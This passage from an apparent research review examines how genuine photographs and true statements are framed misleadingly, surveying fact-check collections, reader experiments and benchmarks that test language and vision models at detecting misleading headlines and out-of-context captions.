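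The samples differ in other ways. The AMMeBa cases date from March 2022 to October 2023, are 96.5% English and come from several platforms. They include only images that contributed to the false claim, which explains why decorative pictures are less common there but not why slanted pictures are also less common. Volunteers on X favour posts from influential accounts, while professionals more often check less influential ones, according to research that Mohammadi and colleagues review. It is unclear how much this affects the mix of techniques.

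Some of the difference may come from the labelling. The model labelled AMMeBa using fact-check articles averaging 573 words, while the notes on X average 28. Borenstein and colleagues checked the model against AMMeBa's existing human labels. Its "mismatch" labels were right 98% of the time, but it found only 72% of the cases that the human labels placed in the corresponding category. If it also missed mismatches on X and labelled some of them slanted, slanted posts would lead there by less than they appear to.

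The two sources are also not fully independent. Borenstein and colleagues found in 2025 that at least 5% of English-language notes link to a professional fact-check. Nobody has measured how much each of these factors contributes, but the form of the notes and the need for checkable claims seem likely to matter most.

### Misleading public statements

*RCMN*, the collection from which Yi took the poverty post, covers spoken and written statements as well as pictures. Its 2,216 cases date from 2019 to 2025. Politicians and candidates made 44% of the statements, and nearly half of the fact-checks came from the American organisation PolitiFact.

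Yi assigned a main misleading mechanism to 2,052 of the cases. Among these, unsupported inference was the most common, at 24.8%, followed by exaggeration at 22.8%, omission or selective presentation at 17.6%, fabrication or alteration at 16.1%, miscontextualisation at 11.2% and misattribution at 7.5%. An unsupported inference is a conclusion, such as a claim about causes, that the available evidence doesn't justify, even if the statements behind it are accurate.

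Omission and miscontextualisation, the categories that most clearly involve genuine material, together make up about 29% of these cases. Many unsupported inferences would also qualify, but an exaggeration may contain a false number, and a misattributed quotation may be invented. Fabrication accounts for 16% of cases, but some of the other 84% may also lack genuine material. Wrong context is less prominent here than in AMMeBa, as one would expect from a collection that includes many verbal claims by politicians and doesn't require a picture.

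AI also helped label this collection. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, extracted the relevant evidence from each fact-check article and any available source material. A model then proposed labels, and human annotators checked both the evidence and the labels. About 35% of the cases received a second check and 15% a third. Yi doesn't report how often annotators agreed with one another. People reviewing a suggested label may also accept one they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

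### Recognising the message without the evidence

Yi used the cases to test five models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Each model received the claim, who made it, when and where, the event it concerned and a short description of the context. It then had to state what a reader would probably conclude and name the mechanism, or answer that the claim was not misleading. It also rated the claim's emotional intensity and apparent purpose.

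The models were good at predicting the reader's conclusion. Claude Fable 5's answer fully matched the meaning of the reference answer in 97% of cases, and the weakest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, did so in 84%. They were much worse at naming the mechanism, which Yi measured with macro-F1. F1 combines how often a model is right when it uses a label with the share of that label's cases it finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all seven labels equally, and a perfect score is 1. Claude Fable 5 scored highest at 0.520, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.383 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.333. Gemma-4-12B scored 0.206 and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.170.

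| Label | F1, Claude Fable 5 | F1, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggeration | 0.647 | 0.586 |
| Fabrication or alteration | 0.634 | 0.521 |
| Unsupported inference | 0.578 | 0.567 |
| Miscontextualisation | 0.508 | 0.350 |
| Omission or selective presentation | 0.463 | 0.276 |
| Misattribution | 0.414 | 0.199 |
| Not misleading | 0.393 | 0.179 |

The models could score higher with the evidence behind the reference labels, which Yi withheld. They did not see the fact-check article, the evidence extracted from it or any pictures. For example, Jim Justice, then governor of West Virginia, posted in August 2023 that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion for the first time. According to the description given to the models, he was criticising President Biden's economic policies. A model can predict from this that readers will blame Biden for the debt, but it needs to know what else affected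 the figure to judge whether the evidence justifies that conclusion. A well-informed person given only the same description might also have to guess.

The low scores for omission make sense for the same reason, since the model must identify something missing from the text. Giving the same models the evidence would show how much of the difficulty came from missing information and how much from poor reasoning.

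The results for reader conclusions and mechanisms are also not directly comparable, because many claims nearly state their intended conclusion, while identifying the mechanism means choosing among overlapping categories. The test also covered only half of the interpretation gap, since the models had to predict what readers would believe but not say what conclusion the evidence supports.

GPT-5.6 Sol helped prepare the data, which could have given it an advantage in the test. It scored highest on emotional intensity and apparent purpose, where the reference labels may reflect its own reading of the evidence. Any such advantage did not put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 on mechanism.

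### What flagged cases leave out

These collections cannot show how common false framing is among all posts. They contain only what somebody noticed and chose to write about, which can exclude a lot. In Wack and Warren's main sample of 29,294 posts, each of which at least one user had asked Grok to verify, 84.4% had no community note and only 3.3% had a displayed one. Some of the posts without notes were presumably accurate, but only 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false had a displayed note. Platforms also remove some of the worst material before researchers can collect it. Dufour and colleagues expect the more harmful posts to disappear faster than fairly benign ones.

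The collections are also poorly suited to testing for false alarms. AMMeBa's raters kept only claims that fact-checkers had found false or misleading, and Borenstein and colleagues removed notes that called a post "not misleading". In RCMN, only 63 cases are not misleading, and another 101 lack enough evidence for a verdict. A detector that called everything misleading would be correct on about 97% of the RCMN cases that have a verdict. It would do much worse on the questions people actually ask. Of the posts in Wack and Warren's study that Grok judged either true or false, it judged 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but a second AI model agreed with about four in five of its verdicts in a sample.

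Researchers could find some of the missing ordinary cases in Community Notes itself. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes defending posts in Wack and Warren's sample, although X's rules prevent it from displaying such notes. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that these notes often begin with "NNN", for "note not needed". Researchers would need to check each case, because a note may argue only that no correction is warranted, without confirming that the post is accurate.

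The collections also cannot show how often AI systems produce false framing. Their categories identify AI-generated pictures, but not whether a person or a chatbot wrote the misleading text beside an authentic picture. Community Notes also rarely covers replies. Wack and Warren found 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to verify, and only one had a displayed note. Grok's own answers are replies, so a collection built from these notes would seldom include a false caption like the one Grok gave al-Qattaa's photograph.

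## Experiments on what readers conclude from headlines and photographs

Flagged posts show how people mislead with genuine material, but not what readers conclude from it. Experiments can measure this by showing people different versions of a headline, caption or correction and asking everyone the same questions. Such studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers now use language models in place of readers.

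### Vaccine stories on Facebook

In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand studied links about COVID-19 vaccines that Americans saw on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline implied that the vaccine was probably responsible, according to *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), a press release from MIT Sloan, Allen and Rand's business school. The story received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation combined.

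The researchers first ran randomised experiments in which thousands of people saw headlines from 130 vaccine stories and reported whether they intended to get vaccinated. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, false claims, such as that vaccines contain microchips, lowered this intention by 1.5 percentage points. A separate group rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. How strongly a headline suggested that the vaccine harmed people's health reliably predicted its effect, whether or not the headline was true.

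Allen and colleagues then used the ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of 13,206 popular vaccine links, and weighted each prediction by the link's views. They estimated that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user, and that unflagged links that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The flagged links were more persuasive per view but received only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views.

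The estimate of the total effect is much less certain than the experimental results. Facebook had about 233 million US users, who each saw a vaccine link roughly 12 times on average. The total effect depends on whether the small effects measured in a survey also occur in a busy feed, add up over many headlines, and last. Three experiments in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) found that seeing one piece of true or false vaccine information did not significantly change people's intentions. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that the average effect of misinformation on intentions is small. Neither finding rules out an effect that is tiny per view but large in total. Allen also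 estimated that the unflagged content prevented about 3 million vaccinations, but she calls this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024).

The 46-fold difference is also between unflagged and flagged links, not between true but misleading headlines and false ones. Some unflagged links may have contained false claims that nobody had checked. A fair report of a real side effect can also make people less willing to get a vaccine without misleading them. The experiments measured people's intentions to get vaccinated, not the interpretation gap.

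Allen gives a clearer example of the gap. The most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 election was about military ballots, mostly votes for Donald Trump, that were found in the trash. The headline left out that there were only nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

### Headlines and hints

A misleading headline can also affect people who go on to read the article. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested headlines that emphasised a secondary point. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* reports that 51 Australian students read invented stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters, each describing a small recent rise and a much larger long-term fall. Students who saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate", scored 58% on a quiz about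 the stories. Those who saw a headline such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up" scored 46%, even though the headline was accurate and they had read the full story.

A second experiment, with 47 students, added photographs to made-up crime reports. When the headline focused on the criminal, students rated a pictured victim or prosecutor less favourably than they otherwise did. Both samples were small. Headlines had no effect on memory when the researchers used opinion pieces instead of news.

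The psychologists Patrick Rich and Maria Zaragoza studied hints within a story. In their experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation*, 357 students read 13 short bulletins about a jewellery theft from a family home. In one version, a bulletin stated that the owners' son may have taken the jewellery box. A second version mentioned only that he was paying off recent gambling debts, and a third did not implicate him. About half of the students in each group then read a correction explaining that the son had been away on business and could not have done it.

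After a 20-minute unrelated task, the students answered questions about the theft, including some that required guesswork, such as how the thief got into a locked drawer. The correction made students rely less on the idea that the son was guilty, but it had much less effect on those who had read only the hint. In *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2016), Rich and Zaragoza report the same difference in a second experiment, which paired the correction with another explanation for the theft. In a third experiment, students who had read the hint were not simply more likely to disbelieve the correction. The psychologists suspect that people hold on to conclusions they have worked out for themselves.

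The son's debts could be real, so the sentence about them would pass a support check. If the hint came from an AI summary, a later correction would probably undo less of the damage than it would after an outright accusation.

Editing the headline before people read it may therefore be more effective. *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (Rony, 2025) tested three kinds of edit with 399 people: adding words that convey uncertainty, restoring missing context and removing emotional language. The edits, especially removing emotional language, made headlines more credible and easier to interpret correctly, without making them less engaging.

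### A chatbot that questions the caption

In *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could help people with out-of-context pairs, which are authentic photographs whose captions put them in the wrong context. One pair combined a photograph of a 2020 pro-Trump parade in Ohio's Amish country with a claim that over 200,000 Amish people had registered to vote for Trump in Pennsylvania in 2024. The main analysis covered about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore.

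The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive no fact-check, links to sources, a written explanation or a conversation with a chatbot. The conversation covered whether the picture matched the caption, whether the evidence matched it, and where the claim came from. The chatbot gave a verdict only after five steps. It followed the checking procedure of Sniffer, a specialised detector of out-of-context image-caption pairs, but ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model, so Sniffer's benchmark scores don't show how accurate the chatbot was.

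Participants then rated how true and how fake each claim seemed. The chatbot group judged claims better than the group without a fact-check, by 0.097 standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen person from the other group about 53% of the time. The gains from the written explanation (0.042) and the links (0.019) were too small to distinguish from chance. The main tests compared each form of help only with no fact-check, so they do not show that the chatbot was better than the written explanation. Each form of help reduced people's stated willingness to share false claims by about 0.12 standard deviations.

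A week later, none of the three groups had kept a detectable advantage. The chatbot group's judgement had declined by 0.1 points on a five-point scale relative to the group without a fact-check. This could be due to chance (p = 0.09), although the researchers also found declines when they analysed India and Singapore separately. They collected the first round of answers between October 2024 and February 2025, so a newer model might explain photographs better, but people would still have to remember how to check a caption without the chatbot.

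### Models in place of readers

Each of these experiments used a small set of stories. To cover thousands, Li and colleagues replaced the readers with models and built MM-Misleading, a benchmark of news previews labelled as misleading or not. One preview has a photograph of soldiers and text describing "Members of the Turkish military" standing guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square. A model inferred from this preview that the army was maintaining order, but the article was about a failed military coup in which more than 265 people died.

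The model h first writes the two interpretations that define the interpretation gap, U_p from the preview (a headline T and an image I) and U_c from the full article C. In a third step, it compares them:

(y, r) = h(T, I, C, U_p, U_c)

The verdict y is 1 if the preview is misleading and 0 if it is not, and r is a written explanation. The model is instructed to answer 1 if the article would significantly correct, restrict or overturn a reader's impression of what happened, its current status, what caused it, who was responsible or how serious it was. If the article only adds detail, the answer is 0.

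The previews came from VisualNews, a collection of news articles with pictures, and covered ten topics such as politics, crime and the environment. GPT-4.1 carried out all three steps, then Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the same previews independently. The two models' labels matched on more than 84% of the previews, and Li and colleagues discarded the rest. The final benchmark has 6,000 previews, half of them misleading, with 5,000 for training and 1,000 for testing.

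Three people checked the labels on the whole test set and agreed with 94% of them. However, the instructions show that they saw the model's two interpretations and its verdict before saying whether their own judgement matched. People are more likely to accept an answer they have already been shown, so 94% probably overstates how often they would have reached the same verdict independently.

### Which previews the models caught

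Li and colleagues tested open models, giving them both the preview and the article. Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest, found 76% of the misleading previews and correctly passed 96% of the others. Smaller models usually missed more:

| Model | Misleading previews found | Other previews passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 76% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 76% | 81% |
| Llama3-VL-90B | 58% | 85% |
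| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% | 95% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 71% | 68% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 34% | 95% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79% | 60% |
| OMGuard | 88% | 84% |

The "Thinking" models reason at length before answering. This helped the small Qwen model find more misleading previews, but the share of other previews it wrongly flagged rose from 5% to 32%. The large Qwen model found no more misleading previews than before, and its false alarm rate rose from 4% to 19%. Li and colleagues explain that reasoning models often treat minor, harmless differences between preview and article as misleading.

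The researchers built OMGuard by training Qwen3-VL-8B on the 5,000 training previews. It learned to produce a verdict and an explanation from the two interpretations, and at test time it writes both interpretations itself. Training raised the share of misleading previews it found from 42% to 88%. A version trained only on the verdicts found 75%. OMGuard learned from the same two models that labelled the test, so part of its improvement may come from adopting their standards.

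A model can do well on this benchmark without seeing the photographs, which seem to have mattered less than one would expect in a test built around them. A headline-only version of the system found 82% of misleading previews and correctly passed 91% of the others. It found fewer misleading previews than OMGuard but raised fewer false alarms, so its overall accuracy was about the same.

### Causes and repairs

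Two experts identified the main reasons previews misled, and a model assigned one to each of the 500 misleading test previews. The most common was missing background or conditions, which the paper reports as 67% in one place and 323 of 500 (about 65%) in another. The others were a false impression of scale, the omission of other viewpoints or controversy, and misleading suggestions about cause or timing.

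A few extra words can often supply missing background. When OMGuard had to find and explain the problem itself, its rewritten headlines removed the misleading impression in 75% of cases. But this test used only the 265 previews that GPT-5 had already successfully repaired in two different styles, and the labelling procedure, not human readers, determined whether each repair had worked.

Some previews were harder to repair because of the photograph. Li and colleagues had a model separate cases that a new headline should fix from those in which the photograph dominated the reader's impression. GPT-5's free-form rewrites worked in 88% of the first group and 46% of the second. The overall rate was 78%, so the second group must have made up about a quarter of cases.

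One of these previews concerned David Kato, a Ugandan gay rights activist. The text described his murder after he won an injunction against a newspaper that had published the names of gay people, and the picture showed the newspaper. The article reported that police had arrested a suspect and blamed a personal dispute, though activists doubted this. A rewritten headline gave both accounts and mentioned that there was "no confirmed link" to the injunction, but the model still labeled the preview misleading because of the picture. That label seems too strict, since the new headline fairly described the disagreement over the motive, which the article did not settle.

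In a pilot with 20 previews that new headlines could not fix, the researchers generated replacement pictures, and the model judged 90% of the revised previews no longer misleading. For published news, they suggest that editors choose a more representative real photograph rather than a generated one.

### False alarms when most previews are fair

Half of the test previews are misleading, but the share in an ordinary news feed is probably much lower. If it were 5%, 50 of every 1,000 previews would be misleading. Qwen3-VL-235B would find 38 of those 50 (76%) and wrongly flag 38 of the other 950 (4%), so half of its alarms would be false.

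More generally, let p be the share of previews that are misleading, s the share of those that the model finds, and f the share of fair previews that it wrongly flags. Then

share of alarms that are false = (1 − p)f / (ps + (1 − p)f)

By this formula, 5% of Qwen3-VL-235B's flags are wrong on the balanced test, where p is 0.5, and 50% are wrong at p = 0.05. For OMGuard, 78% are wrong at p = 0.05, although both models have an accuracy of 86% on the test. Accuracy on a balanced test is a poor guide to which model would screen a feed better. OMGuard might suit an editor who wants to catch as many problems as possible and can dismiss the mistakes, but a platform that used it to label posts automatically would wrongly accuse many publishers.

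The result for Qwen3-VL-235B depends on about 20 false alarms among the 500 fair previews in the test. If 5% of previews are misleading (p = 0.05), the true share of alarms that are false could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 59% because of sampling error alone. The 5% is also an assumption. If 15% of previews were misleading, 23% of the alarms would be false.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, sorted 63,926 Chinese headlines by how strongly they framed the news. Headlines that used suspense, threat or several devices at once made up 6.8% of those from the news agency Xinhua and 17.2% of those from Jingchu Net. Such framing does not by itself make a headline misleading.

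### How far to trust the labels

Discarding the previews on which GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed made the labels more consistent but the test easier. The two models disagreed on up to 16% of the previews they labelled, and a model screening a real feed would have to judge such cases too. Rony's work suggests that models handle them worse. In a study of 60 headlines, six journalists assessed three language models' explanations of why headlines were misleading. The explanations matched human reasoning well when people agreed about a headline, but often failed to convey that a disputed headline could be read in different ways.

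Agreement between two models also doesn't rule out errors that both make. They may share assumptions about what an ordinary reader infers, and a picture can affect a model's labels in unexpected ways. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) asked 13 models to decide whether phrases in 200 sentences were figurative or literal, and told them to ignore any accompanying picture. Adding a picture that matched the sentence changed 20.5% of the labels, and one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. When the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of the differences followed the meaning shown. This result may not apply to MM-Misleading, where the pictures are relevant to the task, but relabelling a sample with different pictures would show how stable its labels are.

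A more basic problem is that the text Li and colleagues call a headline often looks, in the published examples, like a caption for one photograph in a longer article. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, used text from the same collection and called it a caption. Li and colleagues tried to remove previews whose text only described the picture, but one remaining example reads like a routine caption for a photograph of Bernie Sanders campaigning in South Carolina. The article was about anger at Wall Street in both parties, so the models labelled the preview misleading. A reader would learn something true about Sanders and little about the article, but it is hard to identify a false belief they would form. Some of the benchmark's "misleading omissions" may be ordinary captions that were meant to describe a photograph, not summarize the article.

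### Tests with closed and newer models

Li and colleagues tested no closed models (ones that outsiders can use but not download). GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had an unfair advantage because they made the labels, but other closed models were available. Wu and colleagues tested closed models from 2024 and 2025 on a related benchmark, DeceptionDecoded.

DeceptionDecoded has 12,000 items based on 2,000 news stories. GPT-4o imagined a publisher's aim and then wrote a faithful, subtly misleading or strongly misleading version of the story's caption or picture. In the caption half, the original photograph stayed in place. The picture half used generated images, so it does not test the misuse of genuine photographs. Each model saw the picture, caption and original article. In the caption half, the results were:

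| Model | Subtle distortions found | Major distortions found | Faithful captions passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| o4-mini | 72.4% | 94.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 93.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 45.9% | 95.7% |

The larger models missed around three in ten subtle distortions even when they had the article. Without it, GPT-4o found only 21.8% of them. Many of the altered captions also add false claims, such as one that blames secret nuclear tests for breaking up icebergs. An ordinary support check could catch that caption, so high scores here are weaker evidence that a model can recognise when a set of true statements is misleading.

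The models' verdicts also depended on what the prompt suggested about the story. Across both halves of the benchmark, GPT-4o normally found 71% of the misleading items. This rose to 88% when the prompt suggested that the story might contain deliberate distortions and fell to 29% when it suggested that the story was reliable. The warning about distortions also reduced the share of faithful items that GPT-4o passed, from 82% to 61%. Someone who asks a chatbot "why is this headline misleading?" may therefore get a different verdict from someone who asks for a summary of the same story.

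These models are now old, and Yi tested newer closed models only without the supporting evidence.

In a test published in November 2026, Zhou and Zhang gave four newer Chinese models the article. They wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events and asked the models to rate, on five-point scales, how misleading each headline was and how severe the event was. Compared with a neutral headline, one with emotional wording and an approximate number raised the severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, and a positive headline lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52 points. Since the headlines described the same event, the models were responding to the presentation, much as a reader might.

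The ratings of misleadingness are harder to interpret. A negative verb in the headline raised the models' ratings by 0.33 to 1.06 points and those of 20 human raters by 0.76 points. Zhou and Zhang treat the models' shift as a weakness, but the more negative headline may actually have been more misleading.

Adding the article reduced the headline's effect on severity by 54% to 80% but did not remove it in any of the four models. The headline also influenced Ecker's students after they had read the whole story. This could affect the labels in MM-Misleading, because the model that compares the two interpretations receives the headline and photograph again before it produces a verdict.

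## Benchmarks that pair real photographs with the wrong caption

The previews in MM-Misleading kept each photograph with its own article. Other benchmarks use out-of-context pairs, in which a real photograph has the wrong caption, and ask a model to decide whether the caption fits the photograph. Fact-checkers have documented many such cases, but researchers' collections of these cases are small, and training a detector can take tens of thousands of examples. Researchers therefore often create false pairs automatically, and their method affects what a model must be able to do to score well.

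### Swapping news photographs

NewsCLIPpings is the largest benchmark of this kind, according to *Multi-MLLM Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Context News Detection* (2025). Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (*NewsCLIPpings*, 2021) built it from VisualNews, the same collection of press photographs that Li and colleagues used. VisualNews draws on the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. A program took the genuine caption of one photograph and attached it to another genuine photograph, published at least 30 days earlier or later, so that only the pairing is false.

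Random swaps would have made the test too easy. When Luo and colleagues gave CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore, a news caption, the right photograph and four random ones, it picked the right one 97% of the time. They therefore used four rules to find more plausible replacements:

| Rule for choosing the new photograph | Example |
|---|---|
| Its content resembles the caption | Flooding in New York, for a caption about the Fukushima nuclear plant after the tsunami |
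| Its original caption resembles the new one | The president of a Japanese company, for the Fukushima caption |
| It shows the same person in a different context | Angela Merkel at a summit, for a caption about Merkel and parliament |
| It shows a similar type of scene | A highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake, for the Fukushima caption |

These rules test different abilities. Merkel really is in the summit picture, so recognising her doesn't help, and the model has to judge the setting. To reject the Chilean highway photo, the model has to know what the Fukushima plant looks like, or at least recognise that the photo shows a highway rather than a power plant.

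The full collection has about 988,000 pairs, but most studies use a balanced subset of 85,360, half of them false. Each caption in the subset appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a model that reads only captions can't exceed 50% accuracy. Luo and colleagues also discarded weak swaps until CLIP rated the wrong photograph at least as good a match as the right one in half the cases.

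The scores from 2021 are now mainly of historical interest. A version of CLIP trained on all the available pairs reached 66% on the balanced subset. Five crowd workers each judged a sample of 200 pairs without a search engine and did about equally well. They accepted 96% of the true pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones, and 31 of the 100 false pairs got past all five workers. Their accuracy was 76% when they felt no need to search and 59% when they thought searching would help.

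### Two captions for one photograph

Fact-checks often show a photograph with both its original caption and a false one. *COSMOS* (Aneja, Bregler and Nießner, 2021) uses this format for a test set of 1,700 photographs, each with two captions from news sites or the fact-checking site Snopes. Half are labelled "out of context", meaning the two captions describe the same part of the picture but assign it to different events. Another 200,000 photographs with 450,000 captions, used for training and tuning, have no such labels.

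The researchers trained a model to match each caption to a region of the picture. If both captions matched largely the same region but differed in meaning, their system classified the photograph as out of context. The system checks the regions because captions that describe different people in the picture may differ for that reason alone. The system reached 85% accuracy, compared with 77% for a language model that compared the captions alone.

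COSMOS doesn't test whether a model can identify the false caption, and both may be false. A "not out of context" verdict doesn't mean the captions are true, since two captions that repeat the same falsehood agree with each other. Someone who sees a suspicious post usually has only one caption and would first have to find another to compare it with.

### Captions from real fact-checks

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, collected 338 cases from Snopes and Reuters. One photograph shows a railway bridge that collapsed into the water in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. A false caption presented it as a scene from the Russia-Ukraine war in 2022. The researchers also searched for a similar picture and found a collapsed railway bridge in Chile. From this material they made three pairs:

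| Type of pair | Photograph | Caption | Number in VERITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Murmansk | Murmansk, 2020 | 338 |
| Miscaptioned | Murmansk | Russia-Ukraine war, 2022 | 338 |
| Swapped | Chile | Murmansk, 2020 | 324 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues use "out-of-context" only for the swapped pairs, but the miscaptioned pairs are also out of context in the usual, wider sense. The swapped pairs resemble those in NewsCLIPpings. The miscaptioned ones are closer to ordinary deception, because somebody made a false claim about that particular photograph.

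The researchers tried to ensure that a model needed both the picture and the caption to classify a pair. They left out cases where the picture only illustrated a false claim, such as one about dead people voting. They also removed giveaway words such as "allegedly" and rewrote true and false captions in the same style. The best early model classified 52.1% of the pairs correctly, compared with about 34% for always giving the same answer. It recognised 71% of the true pairs and 52% of the swapped ones, but only 33% of the miscaptioned ones.

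### One photograph, two ways to check it

One way to check the Murmansk photograph is to compare it with the caption about the war. The picture shows a wrecked railway bridge, as the caption says, so everything visible fits. The picture might also contain a clue to the date or place, such as a sign, but it may not.

Someone who wants to deceive can choose a false caption that nothing visible in the photograph contradicts. The true and false captions may then fit the picture equally well. A detector that judges only this fit can't tell which is true, and better image recognition wouldn't help because the missing information isn't in the picture. A large model might still answer correctly, but only by using other information, such as what it memorized about the photograph during training.

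The alternative is to find out where the photograph came from before judging the caption. Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025), in *COVE*, built a system that does this in several steps:

1. It runs a reverse image search and collects captions from web pages that use the photograph. It also searches for the caption and compares the pictures it finds with the photograph.
2. It looks for people, buildings and other things in the photograph that have Wikipedia pages, and a vision model describes what is visible.
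3. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, uses this evidence to answer seven questions about the photograph: who published it, when and where it originated, why someone took it, which people and things it shows, and what event it depicts. It can answer "unknown".
4. If the date or place is missing, the system generates questions that might narrow it down and looks for answers in Wikipedia.
5. A language model compares the caption with the seven answers, without seeing the photograph.

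For the bridge, a successful search would return Murmansk and June 2020, which contradict the caption about the war. COVE can also reach a verdict after the first step, for example if the caption exactly matches one a website used with the same photograph.

The final comparison is a support check that uses the recovered context as the source. It can detect the wrong date in the bridge example, but it can't detect slant in a post whose details about the picture are correct.

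Recovered context can also help people check other captions for the same photograph. Tonglet and colleagues gave six students 90 new captions for 30 photographs. Three students then saw COVE's account of each photograph's context, and their accuracy rose from 34% to 86%. The other three saw explanations from the detector Sniffer, and their accuracy rose from 39% to 60%. Sniffer often explains only what was wrong with an earlier caption, which may not help with a new one.

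The study was small, and it somewhat favoured COVE because it used only photographs for which COVE had answered at least six of the seven questions. The starting accuracy was low because the students believed most captions, and 68 of the 90 were false. A student who rejected every caption would have scored 76%.

### From newspaper photographs to real cases

Tonglet and colleagues also built 5Pils-OOC, a test set of 624 photographs that the fact-checking organisations Factly, PesaCheck and 211Check had investigated. Many of the photographs come from India and Ethiopia. Each photograph in the set appears once with the false caption that the fact-checkers examined and once with an accurate caption that GPT-4 wrote from their findings. The researchers compared COVE with Sniffer and two other detectors, RED-DOT and AITR. All four could use evidence from the web.

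| Detector | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | False captions found, 5Pils-OOC | Accurate captions passed, 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 42.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% | 81.4% |
| Sniffer | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% | 86.4% |
| COVE with Llama 3 | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% | 33.0% |
| COVE with Llama 3, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 99.7% |

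Random guessing would score 50% on either benchmark, so the detectors lost nearly all their advantage over chance on real cases. COVE found far more of the false captions than AITR and Sniffer did, but it also rejected two thirds of the accurate ones. A fact-checker could not rely on any of these systems for a verdict.

The difference between the benchmarks has several causes. Press photographs are of higher quality, and the pages that carry them usually have informative captions. Few of the pages found for 5Pils-OOC had captions, so the researchers used page titles instead, some of them in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi or Telugu. COVE also sometimes matched African and South Asian photographs to irrelevant Wikipedia entries, which caused a third of its errors in a sample from 5Pils-OOC. On a scale where 100 is perfect, its score for dates fell from 41.5 on NewsCLIPpings to 7.0 on 5Pils-OOC, and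 its score for locations fell from 51.6 to 28.9. The experiment doesn't show how much the language, the photographs and the captions each contributed to the drop in accuracy.

Llama 3 was very accurate once it had the context (last row of the table), which suggests that the main difficulty is finding that context. But the 99.7% for accurate captions is partly circular, because GPT-4 wrote those captions from the same context that Llama 3 received. The 92.1% for false captions is better evidence, because those captions came from real cases.

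### Shortcuts in the way the pairs were made

The high scores on NewsCLIPpings partly reflect a shortcut, a regularity in a test set that lets a model answer correctly without doing the intended reasoning. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, showed this with a deliberately simple detector. They searched the web for pictures using the caption and for text using the photograph, and kept the closest match from each search. They calculated six similarity scores between the photograph, the caption and the two search results. A standard classifier given only these six scores reached 90.2% on NewsCLIPpings, about the same as RED-DOT. It kept most of its accuracy when trained on 710 examples, 1% of the usual number.

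The detector works because search engines index these four news outlets well. If a pair is true, searching for its caption often returns the same photograph. If the program has swapped the photograph, the search returns the original, which looks different. The detector can answer correctly without working out what either picture shows.

COVE benefits from this too. One of its early rules rejects a caption if the identical caption already appears online with a clearly different picture. On a sample from NewsCLIPpings, its rules for such matches found more than a third of the false pairs before the system had established any context. Every false caption in NewsCLIPpings is the true caption of another published photograph, but an invented caption, like the one about the war, may have no original for a search to find. In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos and colleagues report that models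 of this kind do worse on miscaptioned photographs.

The simple detector also shows a weakness in the safeguard that Luo and colleagues built with CLIP. They had filtered the pairs so that one version of CLIP would choose the true photograph over the false one only half the time. With a larger version, the similarity between photograph and caption correctly classified 81% of the pairs without a web search. The two tasks differ slightly, but a filter based on one model evidently doesn't keep a benchmark hard for later models.

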